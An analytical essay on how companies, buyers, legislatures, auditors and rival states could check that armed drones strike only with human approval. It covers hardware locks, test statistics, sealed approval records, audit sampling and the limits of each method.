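An armed drone needs the same camera, computer, radio and missile whether or not it waits for human approval to fire, so an inspector could not tell from these parts which way it operates. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting.

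The inspector could ask to read the software, but armed forces would probably refuse. Even if they agreed, they could install a different version after the inspector left, as Altmann notes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). The hardware also doesn't show what a crew did with the drone last month, or whether the operator looked at the video before pressing "approve". So when a software setting changes the mode, the inspector can't settle any of the three claims by examining the hardware.

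Inspection would work better for a broader ban. According to Altmann, inspectors could verify a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles by looking for guns, bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. But around 40 countries own armed drones, and he doesn't expect them to give the drones up soon.

### Design reviews and hardware locks

A company can make inspection more useful by building the restriction into hardware, such as a lock that keeps the warhead from arming until the operator approves a target. If the lock is a separate circuit that no software update can change, engineers who know the design can check that it is there and that it works. The company could let the buyer's engineers do this, and the buyer could bring in an outside laboratory.

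US policy already requires some of what such a review would need. The Department of Defense requires weapons with autonomous functions to be appropriately protected against tampering and to use technology that "relevant personnel" can audit. The department decides who counts as relevant, so the requirement does not give outsiders access.

Even a good lock can detect only that a valid signal arrived, not whether a person or a program sent it. It also controls the warhead but not the steering, so a drone approved to hit one truck might still follow another.

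Jamming also forces the designer to choose how long an approval stays valid after the link fails. If it expires after ten seconds, many jammed drones will fail just before impact, but if it lasts an hour, a drone can strike long after the operator has lost sight of the scene.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate locks for the chips that train AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to check compliance with AI treaties, describes a processor in a tamper-proof case that keeps verifiable records of a chip's activity and erases its secrets if someone breaks in. Other proposals would prevent a large training run from starting until several governments had signed a cryptographic approval. A similar lock on a weapon might require approval from both the operator and the commander.

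The review found no prototype of this kind of shared control. It also lists unsolved problems, such as who manages the keys, how much delay the approvals add, and what happens when someone who has to sign doesn't respond. These problems would be worse for a weapon, because a crew watching a moving truck can't wait an hour for approval the way a training run usually can.

### Testing and legal reviews

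Testers can try to provoke an unapproved attack by showing the drone a target, withholding approval and cutting the radio link. If it never attacks in 1,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%. That still allows for up to about 300 unapproved attacks in 100,000 such missions. The result applies only to the software version and mode tested.

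The armed force and the maker can run these trials, and so could an outside laboratory if it had the weapon. Trials can reveal an autonomous mode but can't prove that none exists.

For software updates, Directive 3000.09 treats a weapon as having a set of operating states and requires testers to identify any new ones after a change. Suppose a drone can be searching, waiting for approval or attacking, and can reach "attacking" only from "waiting for approval". An update that let it go straight from searching to attacking would change its "state transition matrix", the directive's term for the list of possible moves between states. The department says such a change "may require" new operational testing of the whole system. This is close to a direct test of whether the weapon can attack without approval, but the results stay inside the department.

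In a weapons review, lawyers assess whether the law permits a weapon. They could therefore approve an autonomous weapon even if its maker had publicly promised never to build one. Their review would help verify the promise only if the use they were asked to assess included human approval. They also can't know in advance how carefully a particular operator will examine a particular target.

### The September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons

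Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shortened some of these reviews in a memo he signed on 28 September 2026, which covers weapons and other equipment for stopping drones. The department's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reposted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says lawyers should complete required reviews of counter-drone weapons "generally within 10 days after receipt of necessary information".

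The memo also stops the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials may give interim approvals when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. According to ExecutiveGov, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. If officials take longer than 30 days, the requester is expected to notify Hegseth's office. Reviewers must treat any delay as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*.

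A corrected version followed on 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), it tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It also sends completed legal reviews to the department's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. This is probably a minor change because the General Counsel's office still receives the reviews, although they now pass through a task force whose job is to speed things up.

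Ten days may be plenty for lawyers to review a jammer that another service has already reviewed. The period starts only when they have the information they need, and the word "generally" allows exceptions. Most targets of these weapons have nobody on board, and the memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use them. The memo is therefore weak evidence that the department is relaxing control over attacks on people.

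Directive 3000.09 often exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review. Legal review is therefore one of the few independent checks on many counter-drone weapons, and it matters more for them than for many other weapons. But legal reviewers now have a reason to approve doubtful cases, because a refusal requires a signed explanation and counts as a risk.

Much will depend on what officials regard as a material change. An update that lets a gun choose its own targets should count, but one that improves how the gun recognises drones might not, even if it also changes what the gun mistakes for a drone.

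In April 2026, before the memo, the Department of War's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, announced a study in *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026) of whether the services had followed the task force's rules on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. The study could show that a service skipped a required test, but its stated aim doesn't include checking whether operators make real decisions.

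### Systems that keep learning

Reviews and tests rely on the assumption that the weapon in the field behaves like the one examined. That assumption is reasonable for a static system, which learns from a fixed set of data before use. A continual learning system keeps learning from new data after delivery, so its behaviour can change without anyone installing an update.

A drone might pass its tests and then adapt to several weeks of combat in which the enemy hides most of its military trucks under dark tarpaulins. The drone may become better at finding those trucks but also start to mistake farm trucks with dark tarpaulins for military ones. Its certificate would still be genuine but out of date, because the drone was tested before it adapted. In an article carried by Homeland Security Newswire, the researcher Ayeza Areej adds that an enemy can use camouflage and deception to distort what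 such a system learns.

Areej proposes limits on where and when adaptive weapons may operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to switch them off or reassess them when their behaviour changes. These would help, but monitoring needs a baseline. An army could keep an unchanged copy of the tested version, give it and the weapon's current software the same pictures at regular intervals, and withdraw the weapon if their outputs differ too much. It could also let the software learn only at a base and test each new version before using it. The system would then be static between updates, but it would adapt more slowly.

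*ARC* (2026), a proposal for regulating civilian robots, suggests another useful limit. It would authorise one identified robot to do one class of task at one site, so a robot authorised for a warehouse would need separate authorisation for a care home. A military version might certify a drone against radar trucks in one desert and require new approval for a city. The drone would then meet fewer unfamiliar situations, but it could still change while operating in the desert.

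Areej doesn't claim that weapons in use already learn from the battlefield, and distinguishes the reported incidents in Ukraine from such learning. Armed forces therefore still have time to decide how to certify weapons that do learn this way before relying on them.

### A sealed record of each approval

Gubrud and Altmann concluded in 2013 that nobody could confirm in advance that a weapon lacked an autonomous mode. They proposed checking after each attack whether a person had ordered it, as a treaty would require. Their scheme depends on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the code.

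The scheme works as follows:

1. The operator and the commander hold physical keys containing codes that identify them, and nobody can operate the weapon without the keys. They may be the same person.
2. The console records the video and data shown to the operator, the commands it receives, and a separate video of the operator's hands and screen.
3. When the operator orders an attack, the system saves the data from just before the target was selected up to the order. The state keeps this file.
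4. A sealed recorder on the console stores a hash of the file and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because everyone knows how it works.
5. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also records when the weapon fired, with a hash of the weapon's own data.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly check both boxes and copy the codes, which reveal nothing about the attack.
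7. If someone later questions a strike, the organisation asks the state for the original file, recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one.

Comparing the time of the order with the time of the launch shows whether the order could have caused the launch. For example, an order the console recorded at 14:02:10 could have caused a missile to leave the drone at 14:02:13, but not at 14:02:05. The console's code on the weapon also shows that the console and weapon were in contact around the time of the attack.

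In his 2024 article, Altmann suggests that the organisation wait until the file no longer matters to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. It could investigate strikes chosen at random or suspicious ones, such as those in which a reaction seems too fast for a person or a swarm splits into more independent groups than the unit has operators to control.

The records could also help show whether an approval was a real decision, because they include what the operator saw. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to judge the attack without relying on the machine's assessment or target recognition, and to hold fire otherwise. By that standard, an operator who saw only a dot and a confidence score should not have approved the strike.

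Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. The scheme also works better for large drones that fire a missile and fly home than for the small drones that do most of the fighting in Ukraine, which destroy themselves on impact. Altmann proposes that the small drones send their data to the control station before they attack, but says the rules for them still need to be worked out. If jamming cuts the link a minute before impact, the station could have a good record of the approval but not of what the drone hit.

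Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. That seems right for a drone the size of an aircraft, but some terminal guidance modules cost only $50 to $100, and a tamper-proof recorder could easily cost more. Every weapon would also have to be registered, which would be a huge task for a country that builds nearly two million drones in a year.

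### Proposals for signed records since 2025

Recent projects on civilian AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people, have developed similar records. These projects suggest some improvements to the 2013 scheme, although none was designed for weapons.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) would record who approved an action, what authority they had, what information they saw, what they decided and when, and any changes they made. It also requires a rule for when no human is available, such as finding another approver or stopping the task. For a drone, the equivalent rule would determine whether it flew home or attacked without approval when nobody answered, so that rule would be worth recording too.

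*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a system in which each approver signs with a private digital key, and others can check the signature against a registry of approvers. The system links the approvals and the software's actions so that an outside assessor can reconstruct the whole sequence. It also uses a tree of hashes, which lets someone prove that one entry belongs to a log without showing the others. An armed force could adapt this to show an auditor the time of an approval and the approver's rank while keeping the video secret. A single hash of the whole file would not allow this, because the auditor would need the whole file to check it.

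A valid signature does not by itself prove who signed a record. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, warns that whoever controls the list of trusted keys decides which key belongs to which person. An army would normally control that list, so its signed records would show only that a person or machine had used a key the army issued. An outside body could hold a copy of the list, but it would still have to trust the army about who held each key when a record was signed.

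A sealed record can still be inaccurate. *ARC* notes that a hash can show that a test certificate existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since, but not that the test was valid or the tester competent. Similarly, a sealed record of an operator pressing "approve" proves that the record is intact, but not that she looked at the target first.

### How many records an auditor would need

An auditor could check a random sample of strike records for strikes made without approval. If a share p of all strikes lacked approval, the chance that n randomly chosen records would all show approval is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of finding an unapproved strike, the auditor must choose n large enough to make (1 − p)ⁿ no more than 5%.

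| Share of strikes without approval | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 1% of strikes lacked approval, an auditor who checked 299 records would probably find at least one of them. An auditor who found none could reasonably conclude that the rate was probably below 1%, but not that it was zero. This makes a promise that a human approves every strike much harder to confirm than one that covers nearly every strike.

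The formula assumes a very large number of strikes. In a campaign of 1,000 strikes, ten of them unapproved, examining 258 records would be enough. If only one strike was unapproved, the auditor would have to examine 950 records, and examining all 1,000 would take little more work.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises an unapproved strike from its record. If auditors recognised only half of these strikes, they would need 598 records instead of 299 to detect a rate of 1%.

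Most importantly, sampling works only if the records are complete and truthful. Suppose a force carries out 10,000 strikes, 100 of them without approval, and 80 of those 100 are never recorded. A sample of 299 records would have less than a 50% chance of including any of the other 20. If all 100 were missing from the records, no sample could include them.

The glass boxes help because the treaty organisation would choose which records to check from its own list of codes, and the state couldn't alter or remove a record after inspectors had copied its code. But the boxes can't reveal a strike that never produced a code. An auditor could look for missing records by comparing the records with the stock of weapons. If a unit received 500 single-use drones, still has 120 and has records of 350 attacks, it needs to explain what happened to the other 30. Some will have crashed or been lost to jamming,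 so a discrepancy is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a breach.

### Whether the approvals were real decisions

Auditors can use the same records to calculate how long operators take to decide and how often they refuse. This is easiest for the armed force, but an outside auditor could do it if given access.

An operator's approval times and refusal rate mean little on their own. A quick approval may concern a target that analysts prepared weeks earlier, and an operator may never refuse a target because a colleague has already removed the bad ones. A long approval time doesn't show that the operator was paying attention. Once units know that auditors are tracking these figures, they may also care more about the figures than about the targets.

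Refusals are more informative when the auditor also knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose analysts recheck a random sample of the vehicles it proposed and find that 10 in every 100 were not military. If operators refused only 1 in 100, they approved at least 9 non-military vehicles in every 100 proposed. They may have been careless or had no way to tell, but either way their approval provided little protection.

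Recording what each operator did before approving would also help. An operator who opened the live video and requested another sensor's view of the target probably made a decision. If the video was available but operators gave 95% of approvals without opening it, most of those approvals were probably nominal.

An internal investigation can go further by interviewing people and reading the intelligence they used. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that Pentagon investigators examining US operations in Iran identified excessive reliance on the Maven system as a factor, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. If the report is accurate, an armed force can find evidence that its people trusted software too much. But such investigations usually begin after something has gone visibly wrong, so they provide little evidence about ordinary strikes.

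### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI's decision to run its models only in data centres offers a different kind of evidence. According to Transformer, the reasoning is that a weapon making its own decisions in battle needs a model on board, because the enemy can cut its connection to a data centre.

This arrangement could let a company control which model the customer uses and perhaps keep a log of requests. OpenAI also says it will run classifiers, programs that sort requests and could flag forbidden ones. A company could use both methods without sending anyone to the battlefield, if its contract and secrecy rules let it see the requests.

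But a weapon can use both an onboard computer and a data centre. Transformer describes drones in Ukraine that recognise targets with a small, cheap computer on board, while software in data centres does the rest. According to Transformer's summary of an *Atlantic* article, Anthropic rejects the idea that keeping a model in the cloud keeps it out of autonomous weapons, because networks can connect drones on the battlefield to data centres.

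Transformer reports that a person with knowledge of the negotiations told *The Verge* that the classifiers couldn't confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack. This is plausible, because the review would happen after the model had given its answer, possibly on a system that OpenAI can't see. The same person said the classifiers wouldn't be allowed to block an action the government considered legal. Both claims come from one unnamed source, and the full contract isn't public.

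Cloud-only deployment is therefore weak evidence that a person approved a strike, and it doesn't show what that person considered.

### Wreckage and whistleblowers

Wreckage is often the only physical evidence the attacked country has. Investigators can look for a radio, identify the computer and sometimes recover the code, as Ukrainian officials say they did after the Zaporizhzhia strike.

A missing antenna can show that nobody was steering a drone by radio, but not who chose the target. Finding an antenna would show even less, since the crew might have switched the drone to an automatic mode.

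Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) calls for international agreements that authorize investigations after an incident. Independent investigators would make the findings easier to trust, because most of the evidence about Russian drones now comes from Ukraine. The investigators would still need access to the site and the wreckage, which a country at war might refuse.

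Whistleblowers can reveal details that can't be learned from wreckage, including how long people spent on each target and what happened to those who refused. Outsiders learned of the alleged 20-second approvals with Lavender because Israeli intelligence officers spoke to journalists. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations of a treaty. Company engineers working alongside military users could also notice a forbidden use.

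But a witness may have seen only one unit, have a grievance, or be unable to give details without breaking secrecy laws. Reporters often can't name their sources, which makes the accounts harder to check, as the dispute over Lavender shows. If nobody comes forward, the force could be keeping its promise, or its members could be afraid to speak.

### What each party can see

Because of secrecy, each possible checker can see different information. The table covers the case where the armed force classifies its strike records and nobody has set up a scheme like Gubrud and Altmann's.

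| Who is checking | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its own design, code, tests and updates | Orders, targets and approvals after delivery, unless it runs the system or has staff on site |
| The buyer | Orders, strike records, training and operators' screens | Source code that the contract doesn't cover |
| A legislature | Budgets, testimony and some secret briefings | Individual strike files, unless the government provides them |
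| An independent auditor | Whatever the buyer agrees to show people with clearance | Strikes that the buyer left out of the records |
| A rival state | Wreckage, radio signals, exercises and other intelligence | What the operator saw and considered |

The buyer can check all three claims better than anyone else, but its own conduct is in question. The company can describe the design in detail but can say very little about the approvals. When an executive promises that a customer will always keep a human in the loop, outsiders should ask how the company would know if the customer stopped.

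A legislature could get better information by funding a weapon only if the armed force keeps approval records and lets an auditor with security clearance sample them. The auditor could then publish how many records they examined and how many showed no approval, while keeping the targets secret. Publishing even these numbers would require the government's cooperation, and the public would have to trust the auditor.

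The Pentagon's targeting manual is unreleased but not classified, according to NDTV, so the department could tell outsiders more about its rules without declassifying anything.

### Exchanges between states

Rival states have the most to gain from checking each other's promises, because they have the least reason to trust each other and each may keep human control only if it believes the other does. But the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, as quoted by Altmann, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission is right if verification means confirming in advance that a weapon has no autonomous mode. Altmann agrees, but argues that checking attacks afterwards could give adequate certainty.

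Altmann also suggests that states exchange photographs and sizes of their remotely operated weapons, accept inspections of their bases and let observers attend their exercises. European states and their neighbours made similar arrangements for tanks and other conventional weapons. Observers might notice a swarm fighting with too few operators, although they would see only what the host chose to show.

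Intelligence agencies can look for larger programmes. Gubrud and Altmann argue that an effective autonomous weapon would need extensive testing in its autonomous mode, which would be difficult to hide on a large scale. They add in a companion post, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, that inspections and national intelligence should reveal any programme big enough to be a serious strategic threat. That may be too optimistic now. The Fourth Law has been testing automatic targeting for small, cheap drones, and those tests would be hard to tell from ordinary flights by satellite.

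A treaty can succeed without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann note that the bans on blinding lasers and on expanding "dumdum" bullets have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. States would probably want more assurance before giving up weapons that matter more to them.

The treaty organisation in the 2013 scheme doesn't exist, and the countries whose records would matter most may not want it. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five states that voted in October 2026 against the UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*. A state that opposes binding rules is unlikely to give inspectors its strike records voluntarily.

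States could start smaller. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hash codes before any treaty exists and confirm, when asked, that a recording is genuine. He also points to the British and Norwegian project on checking nuclear disarmament as a model for testing the equipment together. Two governments could try the recorders on one type of drone in an exercise, where the records would contain no real targets. This would show whether the recorders work under jamming and how much they cost, but not how either country fights.
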